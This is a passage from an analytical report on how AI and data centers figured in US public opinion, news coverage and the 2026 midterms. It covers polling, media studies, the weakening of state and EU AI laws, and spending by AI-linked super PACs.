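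The item therefore doesn't measure how much safety rules mattered to respondents, and probably few of the 56% had them in mind. In the August survey, only 13% of respondents mentioned a general distrust of AI or its industry when they explained their view of data centers. Candidates also focused on data centers, which made up by far the largest share of the AI policies on their websites, according to Desjardins and Anderson's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

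Even for data centers alone, the figure depends on the answer choices. In May 2026, Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked how important candidates' views on data centers would be to people's votes, and 26% said very important and 45% somewhat important. The top answer is close to the exit poll's 23%, although the election was still six months away. The second answer is higher, perhaps because "somewhat important" is a lower bar than "a major factor."

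News organizations that report similar exit poll figures are probably using the same interviews, so their agreement doesn't make the figures more reliable. In 2025, ABC, AP, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC all used one poll by the research firm SSRS, according to CBS News (2025). "Exit poll" is a loose name for it. SSRS's *State level findings 2025 voter polls* explains that the firm combined interviews at polling places with mailed invitations, phone calls, texts and online panels, which lets it reach people who vote early or by mail.

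### Why the 66% to 31% split proves little

CNN also reported that voters who called AI and data centers crucial chose Democrats over Republicans by 66% to 31%, a lead of 35 points. Democrats led the overall House vote by close to 13 points, based on figures in Strength In Numbers' *Why it matters that 2026 wasn't all turnout* (2026). If both are correct, Democrats led by about 6 points among the remaining 77% of voters. This difference alone does not establish that AI and data centers doubled the Democratic margin from 6 points to 13.

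That conclusion assumes that the "crucial" voters would otherwise have split like everyone else, which there is little reason to believe. Scripps News reports that 98% of Democratic House voters disapproved of President Trump and that 62% called corruption crucial to their vote. Most Democrats who were angry about data centers had many other reasons to vote as they did. Many grievances went with a Democratic vote in 2026. For example, Boak and colleagues found that people who were very concerned about everyday costs also voted overwhelmingly for Democrats. If we credited each issue with the whole difference between the voters who stressed it and the rest, the total could easily exceed the Democratic lead.

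Democrats may also have been readier to call an issue crucial. They were out of power and, as CBS News (2026) found, particularly likely to be angry. The cost of living was also more crucial to Democratic voters than to Republican ones, though immigration enforcement was more crucial to Republicans. By the figures above, roughly 27% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters called AI and data centers crucial. The general mood of the two parties could explain that 10-point gap without anyone having switched.

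Voters' choice of candidate could also have influenced their views on the issue. Many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centers, and a voter who already supported one of them might have come to share the concern. An exit poll interviews people once, after they have voted, so it can't distinguish this voter from one who chose the candidate because of data centers.

The August survey in Talking Points Memo provides better evidence. Among opponents of local data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely than other respondents to plan to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics, so the link isn't just a result of Democrats disliking data centers and also voting for Democrats. But two independents with the same ideology can differ in how angry they are about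 prices or Trump, and that anger could affect both their view of data centers and their vote. To show that AI changed votes, researchers would have to follow the same people from before the issue arose, or find out how they would have voted if the candidates had agreed about it.

### A rise from almost nothing

AI has become more important to American voters since 2023, but few polls measured it early enough to show by how much. Pew's July 2026 survey report gives results going back to 2021 on consumer prices and to 2016 on immigration policy, but only July 2026 results for its questions on AI in the economy and on which party people agree with about AI. Pollsters don't usually ask about an issue until they expect people to have a view, so the fact that these questions appeared late is a modest sign that AI has become more important to voters.

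In June 2018, Pew asked registered voters by phone which issue they most wanted the candidates in their state or district to discuss, without giving them a list. The published answers include trade, religion and Russian interference at 1% each, but nothing on technology. When Pew asked again in July 2026, 2% named technology and AI, the same share as named crime. The comparison is rough, because the 2026 survey covered all adults, mostly online, and the 2018 survey put 10% of answers under "other".

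Climate Power found that AI was rising in importance faster than any other issue it tracked. AI was still below average, however, so its rapid rise does not mean that it outweighs the issues that decide elections. Climate Power also campaigns about data centers and energy, which gives it an interest in the finding. Senior congressional staff, whose jobs depend on judging public opinion, still ranked AI low in the spring. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them to choose the three issues that they expected to matter most to voters in the midterms. AI and data centers were among the choices of 6%, while 93% included inflation. Democratic and Republican staff gave similar answers.

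Seven months later, 56% of voters said in the exit poll that data centers were at least a major factor. Some of that gap is real growth, since opposition to data centers spread quickly over the summer, but much of it must come from differences in the questions. The staff could name only three issues, and by that standard they may have been right, since 1% to 3% of voters named AI as their top issue in the autumn.

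All these polls are American, so they can't show whether AI matters more to people in countries where they worry less about prices, or where the political parties disagree more about the technology.

### Which party voters trust on AI

An issue can be very important to a voter and still not affect her choice if she thinks the parties are equally good or bad on it. In the example at the start of this section, candidate B was 9 points better on AI. If the candidates were equal on AI, the issue would not affect her choice, however much weight she gave it.

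For many Americans, the weight of AI against other issues seems to be close to zero. In Pew's July survey, 24% agreed more with the Republican Party on AI policy, 21% agreed more with the Democratic Party, and 51% agreed with neither. That was the highest share for "neither" of any policy area in the survey. The next highest was 33%, on the budget deficit, and the share on immigration was 21%. Only 17% agreed strongly with either party on AI, compared with 43% on immigration.

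"Neither" could mean that people dislike both parties' policies or that they don't know what the policies are. Pew's question doesn't distinguish between the two. People who don't know the policies would be easier for a candidate to win over, because a clear announcement might be enough, while those who dislike them would want to know what the announcement contained.

An earlier survey points the same way, though it asked a different question. Between February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, asked 1,330 adult citizens whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that AI regulation drew the most answers of "about the same", at 24%. Answers still split by party, with 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans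 saying that Harris would have done better. That 65-point gap was large, though it was the smallest of the eight. People fall back on their party when a question names its leaders, even if they know little about what either leader would do.

The same survey found that 65% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Unlike with most questions about AI rules, people answering this one have to compare what they want with what they think they have, which is the gap in Wlezien's thermostat model. If Annenberg repeats the question after a state strengthens or weakens its law, comparing the answers could help show whether the public has noticed, which a single survey can't do.

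The midterm campaign apparently did little to settle which party voters trusted on AI. Roughly half of those who had just voted for a Democratic House candidate saw neither party as able to handle it, according to Scripps News. This is another reason to doubt that AI explains the 66% to 31% split. Some of the Democrats who called the issue crucial must have trusted their party on it, but others probably voted for a party they expected to handle it no better than its opponents.

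Strength In Numbers found in June 2026 that people trusted Democrats over Republicans by 13 points on the country's most important issues. Before the 2024 election, Gallup had found Republicans ahead by 5 points on whichever problem each respondent considered most important. Opinion had therefore moved a long way towards Democrats on issues such as prices, where voters saw a difference between the parties, but about half the country still favoured neither party on AI.

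## What the news covers, and who notices when a rule is weakened

Some of the Americans who agree with neither party on AI policy probably don't know what either party has done about it, and most of them could only find out from the news. If journalists report that a law has passed but not what it requires, someone can read about AI every day and still not notice when a legislature cuts the fine for violations.

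### Which dangers get space

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos counted the harms that journalists connect with AI. They collected English-language articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o found 12,385 articles that mentioned at least one harm and sorted the harms into seven categories. Its sorting agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample of 300 harms.

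Of the American articles, 37% mentioned economic, social or environmental harm and 31% mentioned deliberate misuse. Discrimination, misinformation and failures of AI systems each appeared in about 20%. Frontier laws deal with some kinds of misuse and system failure, so these figures might suggest that Americans read a good deal about the dangers these laws address.

The categories are very broad, however. In right-wing outlets, 43% of articles mentioned misuse, but many of the examples were attempts to make AI "woke". Left-wing outlets wrote about extremist content and false claims of voter fraud, but very rarely about AI helping terrorists with biological weapons. When covering system failures, left-wing outlets tended to write about unreliable chatbots, while right-wing outlets wrote more about human extinction. The share of articles about the catastrophes in SB 1047 or SB 53 must have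 been well below 31%. Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles they identified, partly because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge readers are probably underrepresented.

North American news about AI is more negative than AI news elsewhere, but mostly because North American news is negative in general. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East with 4,000 articles on other subjects. They used two language models to rate the tone of each article and state the moral of its story. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, against 13% to 15% in the other regions. But 41% of North American articles on other subjects were negative too, so coverage of AI there was, if anything, less negative than the rest of the news.

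North American stories about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely than others to have a cautionary moral, though the gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers accounted for tone. They counted "regulation" as a cautionary theme, so an article that only welcomed a new law could have been classed as cautionary. Such articles can make readers much more cautious about AI without telling them what any rule requires.

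### Who gets to explain AI

Before ChatGPT was released, politicians often appeared in news about AI but seldom explained it. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) studied 1,588 articles published in eight American, British, German and Swiss newspapers between November 2020 and November 2022. Trained coders recorded each interpretation of AI and who offered it. Journalists supplied 63% of the interpretations, business 13%, scientists 12% and politicians 3%.

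The same team also ran a program that counted each time a person or organization was the subject of a sentence, and politicians made up 33% of these actors. The two methods measure different things. A minister who announces an AI strategy counts as an actor, but if the journalist then explains what AI will do to the economy, the interpretation is the journalist's. Readers of this kind of news learn that politicians are acting, but learn much less about what politicians think the action will achieve.

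Company leaders have had more space in the news. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* summarizes a study of 12,000 articles from 2025, in which chief executives made up 43% of the leading groups of commentators. Carma, which sells media monitoring, gives little detail in the summary about how it classified the articles. Carma also reports that in early 2025, coverage began to treat AI companies rather than governments as mainly responsible for AI's risks. If readers came to think the same, they might see a promise by companies to supervise themselves as a reasonable answer.

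*Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three major American dailies, found that their coverage was generally cautious but became more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. The Reuters Institute's earlier study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, found that nearly 60% of British articles on AI were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry. Neither study counted how often a story about a rule mentioned the penalty for breaking it.

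### Four newspapers and one law

*Multifocal analysis of narratives and representations of the European AI Act* (Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez, 2026) is the closest thing to such a count. It examines how four Spanish news outlets, El País, El Mundo, El Español and El Diario, covered the EU's AI Act from January 2020 to August 2024. The researchers started with 306 items, removed those with too little text, and coded the remaining passages by theme and tone.

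Risks were the most common theme, with 488 of 3,965 coded passages. Legal implications, including comparisons with the EU's data protection law, came second with 473, and human rights and European values third with 450. Penalties weren't among the ten most common themes, but some passages about legal implications may well have mentioned fines, since the data protection law is known for large ones. The study therefore can't show that the newspapers ignored penalties.

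The results for tone are clearer. The coders marked 1,094 passages as critical and 1,056 as positive, but only 49 of 3,334 (about 1.5%) as educational or explanatory. Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez conclude that the coverage seems to address politicians, experts and interested organizations more than the people the Act is supposed to protect. The two coders reached full agreement by discussing their differences, which is weaker evidence than independent agreement, but resolving those differences another way is unlikely to have turned 1.5% into a large share.

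The papers also reported conflict over the law, but they usually covered the two sides in separate stories, so readers could rarely compare them. Company lobbying appeared in 79 passages and digital rights groups in 62. El Español didn't mention any digital rights group directly, but readers of the other papers could learn that such groups were monitoring the text. EDRi, a European network of these groups, was "totally delighted" with one version and "surprised and disappointed" by another. Someone who read both quotations would know that the Act had changed and whether EDRi thought it had improved or worsened, but might well not know which duty had changed.

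### Does attention fade?

Anthony Downs, an American economist, offered the best-known account of how public interest in a problem rises and falls. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) he described an issue-attention cycle with five stages:

1. A problem exists, but only experts and interest groups care about it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem.
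3. People realize how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or frightened by the subject.
5. Another issue takes over, though the agencies and laws created earlier may survive.

Downs thought the cycle applies to problems that hurt only a minority at any one time, come from arrangements that benefit many people, and stop being exciting. AI meets at least the first two conditions, because most people have not suffered serious harm from it and many use it every day. If AI followed the cycle, lawmakers could strengthen a rule during the second stage and weaken it during the fourth, when fewer people were paying attention.

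Couaran, Pathania and Nair (2026), in *Framing Generative AI Governance in Online News*, provide data that can test part of this. They gathered 1.1 million online articles about generative AI and its governance, published in many countries from November 2022 to June 2026, and scored how prominent certain themes were each month. The scores can be used to compare periods, but they are not percentages. The table gives simple averages of the monthly scores.

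| Period | Risk and safety | Regulation and governance | Competition and jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| 2024 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| 2025 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| January to June 2026 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

Regulation became less prominent in the news every year, and by early 2026 its prominence was 39% below the 2023 level. Risk peaked as a topic in 2024 and then fell by about half. Competition and jobs declined less as topics and recovered a little in 2026. So far this looks like the fourth stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle, in which public interest gradually declines.

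Monthly changes fit his cycle less well. He described one rise and one long decline, but attention to regulation peaked in February 2023, fell by more than two-thirds by the summer, doubled in October and peaked again in January 2025. The European Commission's research center, JRC (2025), counted 293,729 mainstream articles on generative AI and also found separate surges, in January 2023, May 2023 and early 2024. Attention to AI seems to come in bursts when something happens, while the underlying trend is a gradual decline.

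The decline also does not necessarily mean that people lost interest. The scores appear to measure how much articles emphasized a theme, so they could have fallen even if the number of articles grew. They stop just before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to the polls on issue importance, American voters were becoming more concerned about AI in this period, largely because of data centers. People may have become more interested in AI while reading less about how governments regulate it.

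Search data can't settle whether public attention follows what the rules enforce. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) compared the share of American and Brazilian news that mentioned AI with Google searches for it, and found correlations between 0.91 and 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in exact proportion. News coverage may prompt searches, or a new product may cause both. Many people who search for AI also just want to use a chatbot. *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026) tried to build a better measure from 20 search terms, including some about governance, but interest in governance and interest in generative AI surged together, so the index doesn't show how many people were looking for a law.

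### Whether talk of extinction hides other harms

Critics of frontier safety laws sometimes argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harm that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American. Some read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

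Headlines about extinction strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first study. Only one result supports the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the third study, with 4,800 people, found no such drop.

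Participants in the third study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. Frontier laws therefore address a danger that most people consider less likely than the harms other AI laws address. This may be one reason campaigners often promote frontier laws alongside more immediate concerns.

The experiments show how individual readers respond just after seeing five headlines, but they don't show how newspapers use their space or how legislatures use their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, similarly argues that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open whether institutions get distracted. One small reason to doubt that they must is that Governor Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on nearer-term AI risks in the month when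 California was arguing over SB 1047.

### Quiet politics

Low public attention affects whom lawmakers listen to. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that organized business usually gets its way on issues that voters don't follow. He studied rules on corporate takeovers in several countries, which matter a great deal to managers but very little to most voters. Managers had expertise that lawmakers needed, and much of the work on the rules took place in committees and informal talks that few reporters covered.

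Business does worse when the public pays attention to an issue, because politicians can then win votes by opposing business and lose them by giving in. Culpepper contrasts takeover law with executive pay, which angers people in a way that takeover law doesn't. Managers therefore found it harder to keep the debate over pay among experts.

Edelman and Culpepper both expected companies to keep following an issue when the public doesn't, but they explained the public's inattention differently. Edelman thought a reassuring law makes people stop worrying, while Culpepper thought voters weren't following the issue in the first place. Culpepper also saw more potential for democratic influence, since the public can start paying attention to an issue and business may then lose.

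AI safety rules have most of the features of a quiet issue. They are technical, they bind a few companies, and those companies know more about the technology than the people who regulate it. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes research that found 27 patterns of corporate influence on AI policy, similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The research used news articles about large AI events as evidence. By Culpepper's reasoning, a study of news articles would miss the most effective lobbying, because journalists would not hear about it.

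### Weaker rules under the same name

SB 1047, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act were all weakened but kept their names, so they can help show whether public attention follows what the rules enforce. Britain has promised an AI law but has not produced one so far.

California's legislature weakened SB 1047 in August 2024, shortly before passing it. Anthropic, one of the companies the bill would have covered, had requested the most important change, which stopped the Attorney General from suing before harm was imminent, according to Brookings. Legislators also replaced the planned Frontier Model Division, a new state office, with a smaller board of experts that would issue guidance and update the thresholds. But Brookings thought that replacing the perjury clause with ordinary civil liability might make little difference, because prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges.

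Polls taken before and after these amendments found almost the same support, 59% in July and 62% in September. People may not have noticed the changes, but the polls worded their questions differently, and none asked whether respondents knew that the bill had changed. Some who did know may have approved, since the Frontier Model Division was one of the less popular parts of the bill in July. A few weeks later, Newsom vetoed the whole bill, which gave much of the press a more dramatic story to cover.

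The RAISE Act is a better test because Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the amendments that cut its maximum fines by 90% came later, in March 2026. Her complaint that the earlier bill was too vague is fair for some of its duties but hardly explains the smaller fines. Opponents of the Act were paying attention, as the super PAC spending against its co-sponsor Alex Bores shows. We don't know whether ordinary New Yorkers noticed, because there are no poll or search data comparing their views before and after March.

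The European Union changed the dates when its rules apply instead of changing the fines. Most duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a package of amendments postponed them until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The package took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties were due to begin. The duties stayed in the Act, so a person who asked whether Europe regulates high-risk AI would still have been told yes.

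The same package banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A journalist with room for one sentence could report either the ban, which anyone can understand, or the new timetable for compliance. Lobbying over such rules began before the package. Meneses-Fernández and Chinea Rodríguez recall that in the consultation before the Act, technology companies wanted to avoid heavy regulation, while civil society groups wanted strict rules. Data are missing on whether the European public noticed the delay.

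### A promise with no deadline

Britain had no AI bill to weaken. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By December 2025, eighteen months after it won, the government had not proposed an AI bill, and Parker (2025) complained about this in *Great (public) expectations*. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had told a parliamentary committee that there would be no "big all-encompassing bill". The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one.

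British voters seem to want what Labour promised. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization that employs Parker and favors stronger AI rules, polled 1,928 British adults in late 2025. Of these, 89% thought it important that AI has an independent regulator, and 82% supported mandatory safety testing. The same share, 89%, agreed that AI products should stay off the market until proven safe, even if this slows things down. People's tendency to agree with survey statements may have raised that figure, but only 38% agreed that Britain should keep up with other countries even if this meant lighter rules.

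None of these questions was about the promise. To show that people noticed, pollsters would have to ask whether they remembered it or whether it changed their opinion of the government. Parker does report that 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's. That concern could be a response to the missing bill or a general view of governments and technology companies.

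An unkept promise is also hard to report. Zai and colleagues describe the AI debate as driven mainly by events, and a delayed bill doesn't produce one. Journalists need an occasion to write about the delay, such as an anniversary, a committee hearing or a report by an institute tracking it. The government can also avoid openly breaking the promise. Prime Minister Keir Starmer said in early 2025 that Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it, a position with no obvious end date.

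### The clause that lost 99 to 1

In 2025 an attempt to weaken AI rules did draw a lot of attention. A clause in President Trump's tax and spending bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Senators later changed it so that a state that passed such laws would lose access to a $500 million fund for broadband and AI infrastructure. Many people saw the clause as a victory for AI companies, according to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues.

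The clause could have been an example of quiet politics, because it was a small part of an enormous bill. The House of Representatives passed the bill with the clause in it on 22 May, but less than six weeks later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Couaran and colleagues compiled scores that let us compare coverage around this fight with coverage around some of the other changes.

| Event | Month | Regulation score the month before | That month | The month after |
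|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final amendments to SB 1047 | August 2024 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Senate debate on the moratorium | June 2025 | 0.68 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| Hochul signs the RAISE Act | December 2025 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act | March 2026 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The moratorium coincided with the largest increase, about 51% in one month, while the amended RAISE Act coincided with a slight fall. This is weak evidence that the press noticed a fight over who may regulate AI and hardly noticed a smaller fine. The articles come from many countries, so a New York law could get heavy local coverage without changing the score. Other news could also have caused the jump in June, and the rise in August 2024 came the month the EU's AI Act entered into force.

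One possible reason the moratorium was so visible is that powerful people stood to lose something. State attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors opposed it in public. Governors can object to losing the power to regulate frontier models even if they have no opinion on the models themselves, and a governor who criticizes a president of the same party makes news. Companies that usually face little opposition in quiet politics faced opponents with lawyers, staff and press offices. When a legislature cuts the fine in an AI safety law, no comparable group loses power.

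The clause was also easy to describe as "no state AI laws for ten years." To understand a change like "the Attorney General may sue only once critical harm is imminent," readers need to know what the Attorney General could do before. And the Senate had to vote by a deadline on a bill that political reporters were already following.

Opponents also presented the moratorium as a children's safety issue. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, led a coalition of 77 organizations against it and commissioned a poll of 1,022 voters in May 2025. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% opposed putting the ten-year ban in the budget bill. When told that a ban could undo protections for children and teenagers, 70% opposed stopping states from regulating. Among Republicans, opposition rose from 50% to 68%.

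That difference suggests the framing helped, especially with Republicans, who might otherwise have sided with their president. But the two questions differed in more than their mention of children, so the poll can't show how much of the 11-point difference the framing caused. Common Sense Media also chose its comparisons to suit its campaign. When it asked voters to choose between protecting children from online dangers and generally avoiding regulation for the sake of growth, 86% predictably chose protecting children and 7% chose avoiding regulation.

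Child protection made the issue matter to people who had no view on frontier AI, but it also moved the discussion away from frontier AI. Voters who opposed the clause because of sexualized AI images had not necessarily heard of the laws on catastrophic risk that it would also have blocked. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, benefited from this opposition, although hardly any of the opposition was about audits or incident reports.

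It is less certain that public opinion decided the vote. Eichen and colleagues polled Americans in April 2025, before the House voted, and found that 58% wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, including 54% of Republicans. They point out that lawmakers acted in line with this majority, "whatever motivated" them. Similar majorities favored SB 1047 in two of the three polls on it, but Newsom vetoed it. The lopsided result also exaggerates how strongly lawmakers opposed the provision, because once a provision is certain to lose, its remaining supporters have little reason to vote for it.

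The vote shows that an attempt to weaken AI rules can attract wide opposition, but it does not show that the public follows what the rules enforce. The moratorium itself imposed no duties or fines on developers, but it would have blocked those in state laws. Its opponents could object to it without knowing what any of those laws required. Most of the argument was about whether states should be allowed to act at all.

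Trump returned to the same goal in December 2025, with the executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. That month, regulation had its lowest score in the series that Couaran and colleagues compiled. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, so this time the governors had no wavering senators to persuade.

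## What elections reward

The 2026 elections offer some evidence on whether voters reward legislators for the duties their AI laws put on companies or just for taking on the industry. Three state lawmakers who had written AI laws or bills ran for the House of Representatives. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado won, and Alex Bores of New York lost. People who had made their money in AI spent tens of millions of dollars on both sides of the argument over regulation, but they spent very little of it asking voters to judge an AI rule.

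### Two networks of AI money

Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) uses federal filings to show that the group has raised $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife, Anna, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Leading the Future buys few advertisements itself and instead funds two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

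Public First wants stricter rules. Jenkins (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, run the group, and that it opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate safeguards. It has a PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC. Much of their money comes from a nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million, though Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company barred the use of its money for elections. This condition may have little effect on campaign spending, because Anthropic's money can pay for the nonprofit's other work and leave more of the other donors' money for campaigns.

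It is unclear which network spent more. Public First spent over $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, a tally of federal filings up to 11 November, reverses the order, with $36.0 million for the groups that want lighter regulation and $26.8 million for those that want stronger regulation. That tally leaves out state races and general advertising about AI policy, which may account for much of the difference. Neither network was among the campaign's largest spenders, since Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million.

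### Three authors of AI laws

Bores ran in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat that Democrats were almost certain to keep. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Groups that favor regulation spent about $19 million supporting him, including about $15 million from Public First.

An early advertisement by Bores's opponents about a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules at least mentioned the kind of law he had sponsored, but others apparently did not. Parallax's *The Quiet Campaign*, an anonymous blog and so a weak source, describes $1.5 million of advertisements that attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company, on tools used by the federal immigration agency. This would be an odd criticism for Leading the Future to make, since The Texas Tribune (2026) lists Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, among the group's backers.

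Bores mostly talked about his enemies. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, quotes him predicting that he would be "the biggest obstacle to their quest for unbridled control over the American worker". A voter could like that without knowing any of the duties in the RAISE Act. New York had cut the Act's maximum fines by 90% about three months before the primary, and this doesn't seem to have become an issue in the race.

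Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second in a field of five. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, so voters couldn't use the law to choose between the two leading candidates. Lasher was also the favorite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Bores's defeat is therefore no evidence that writing an AI law loses votes.

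Some of Bores's allies think the attack helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. The attack may well have made him famous, but $19 million of friendly advertising would have too, and Calvin's account doesn't separate the two effects. In Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, Carson calls the result a tactical defeat but a "strategic victory". Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, replied that Carson was spinning a failure.

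Wiener wrote both SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, and SB 53, which Newsom signed. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch report. NDTV Profit calls him the architect of a sweeping AI law but doesn't report what he told voters about it. San Francisco reliably elects Democrats, and he had represented the city in the state Senate since 2016, so voters had many other reasons to vote for or against him. His career suggests that a politician can sponsor a bill with fines in the tens of millions of dollars, then settle for a law that caps them at $1 million, without obvious harm from either.

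Rutinel's campaign is the best evidence that an AI law can be an asset to a candidate. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), he made his record of supporting state AI laws central to his bid. However, the law that Colorado passed in 2024 was mainly about discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, not about catastrophes caused by frontier models. 2026 was also an exceptionally good year for Democrats. *Election Night 2026* (The Bench, 2026), a memo by a group that recruits Democratic candidates, counts 33 Democrats who had won or were leading in seats that Trump had carried by at least 10 points. A Democrat could therefore have expected to win Rutinel's closely divided district, Colorado's 8th, without mentioning AI.

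Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, refused when the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs in his campaign and won his June primary for the state Senate. Because he is a Republican, a swing to Democrats can't explain his success. His win fits the survey experiment on doomed bills, in which voters who agreed with a legislator rewarded them for trying. But this is one local race, and he may have won for reasons unrelated to AI.

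### Why win rates mislead

Shortly after the election, NDTV Profit reported that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First had won, or 59%. Leading the Future had 41 winners out of 48, with two races still uncalled, including Mississippi's Senate race, so its final total must be between 41 and 43, or 85% to 90%. On these figures, Leading the Future, which wanted light regulation, had a much higher win rate.

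A win rate, though, depends mostly on whom a group chooses to support. If a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50% chance, it should expect about 43 winners out of 48 even if its money changes no votes. Leading the Future seems to have chosen similarly. Stan, citing WIRED, notes that it spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

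Groups with a much worse reputation can also have high win rates. Of 185 candidates backed by AIPAC and other pro-Israel groups, 169 won, or 91%, according to The New Arab's *US midterms 2026* (2026). In the same year, AIPAC and its affiliates lost a Senate primary in Michigan after spending close to $30 million on it, reportedly their largest spending on a single race.

Public First's record also depended heavily on the kind of candidate it backed. By July it had taken sides in 11 races, and all its candidates except Bores had won, according to a news article reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. That month it announced $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress it considered supportive of AI safety. Several of its Republicans then lost in November. Backing Republicans in a Democratic year was enough to lower its win rate, even if voters had not turned against AI rules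 between the summer and the autumn.

Counting dollars instead of candidates gives a different ranking. PaidForPolitics found that, in the general election races called by the time of its tally, 77% of the money from groups wanting stronger regulation had gone to the winning side, against 69% for groups wanting lighter regulation. But the 77% is a share of only $1.1 million, so another expensive race could have reversed the order. In White's *Election results*, a tracker that combines AI and cryptocurrency money, donors got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 primaries (91%), but only 72% of their dollars were on the winning side, because the races they lost tended to be the expensive ones.

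Winning candidates do not always help the groups that spent money to elect them. Ben McAdams of Utah was one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, but after winning he called for "federal guardrails" and warned that AI could "destroy our kids". In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor and came out in favor of state AI regulation. Public First had also run advertisements for Donalds. Both networks could count his election as a success, although they disagree about whether states should regulate AI at all.

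### The price of a Senate seat in South Carolina

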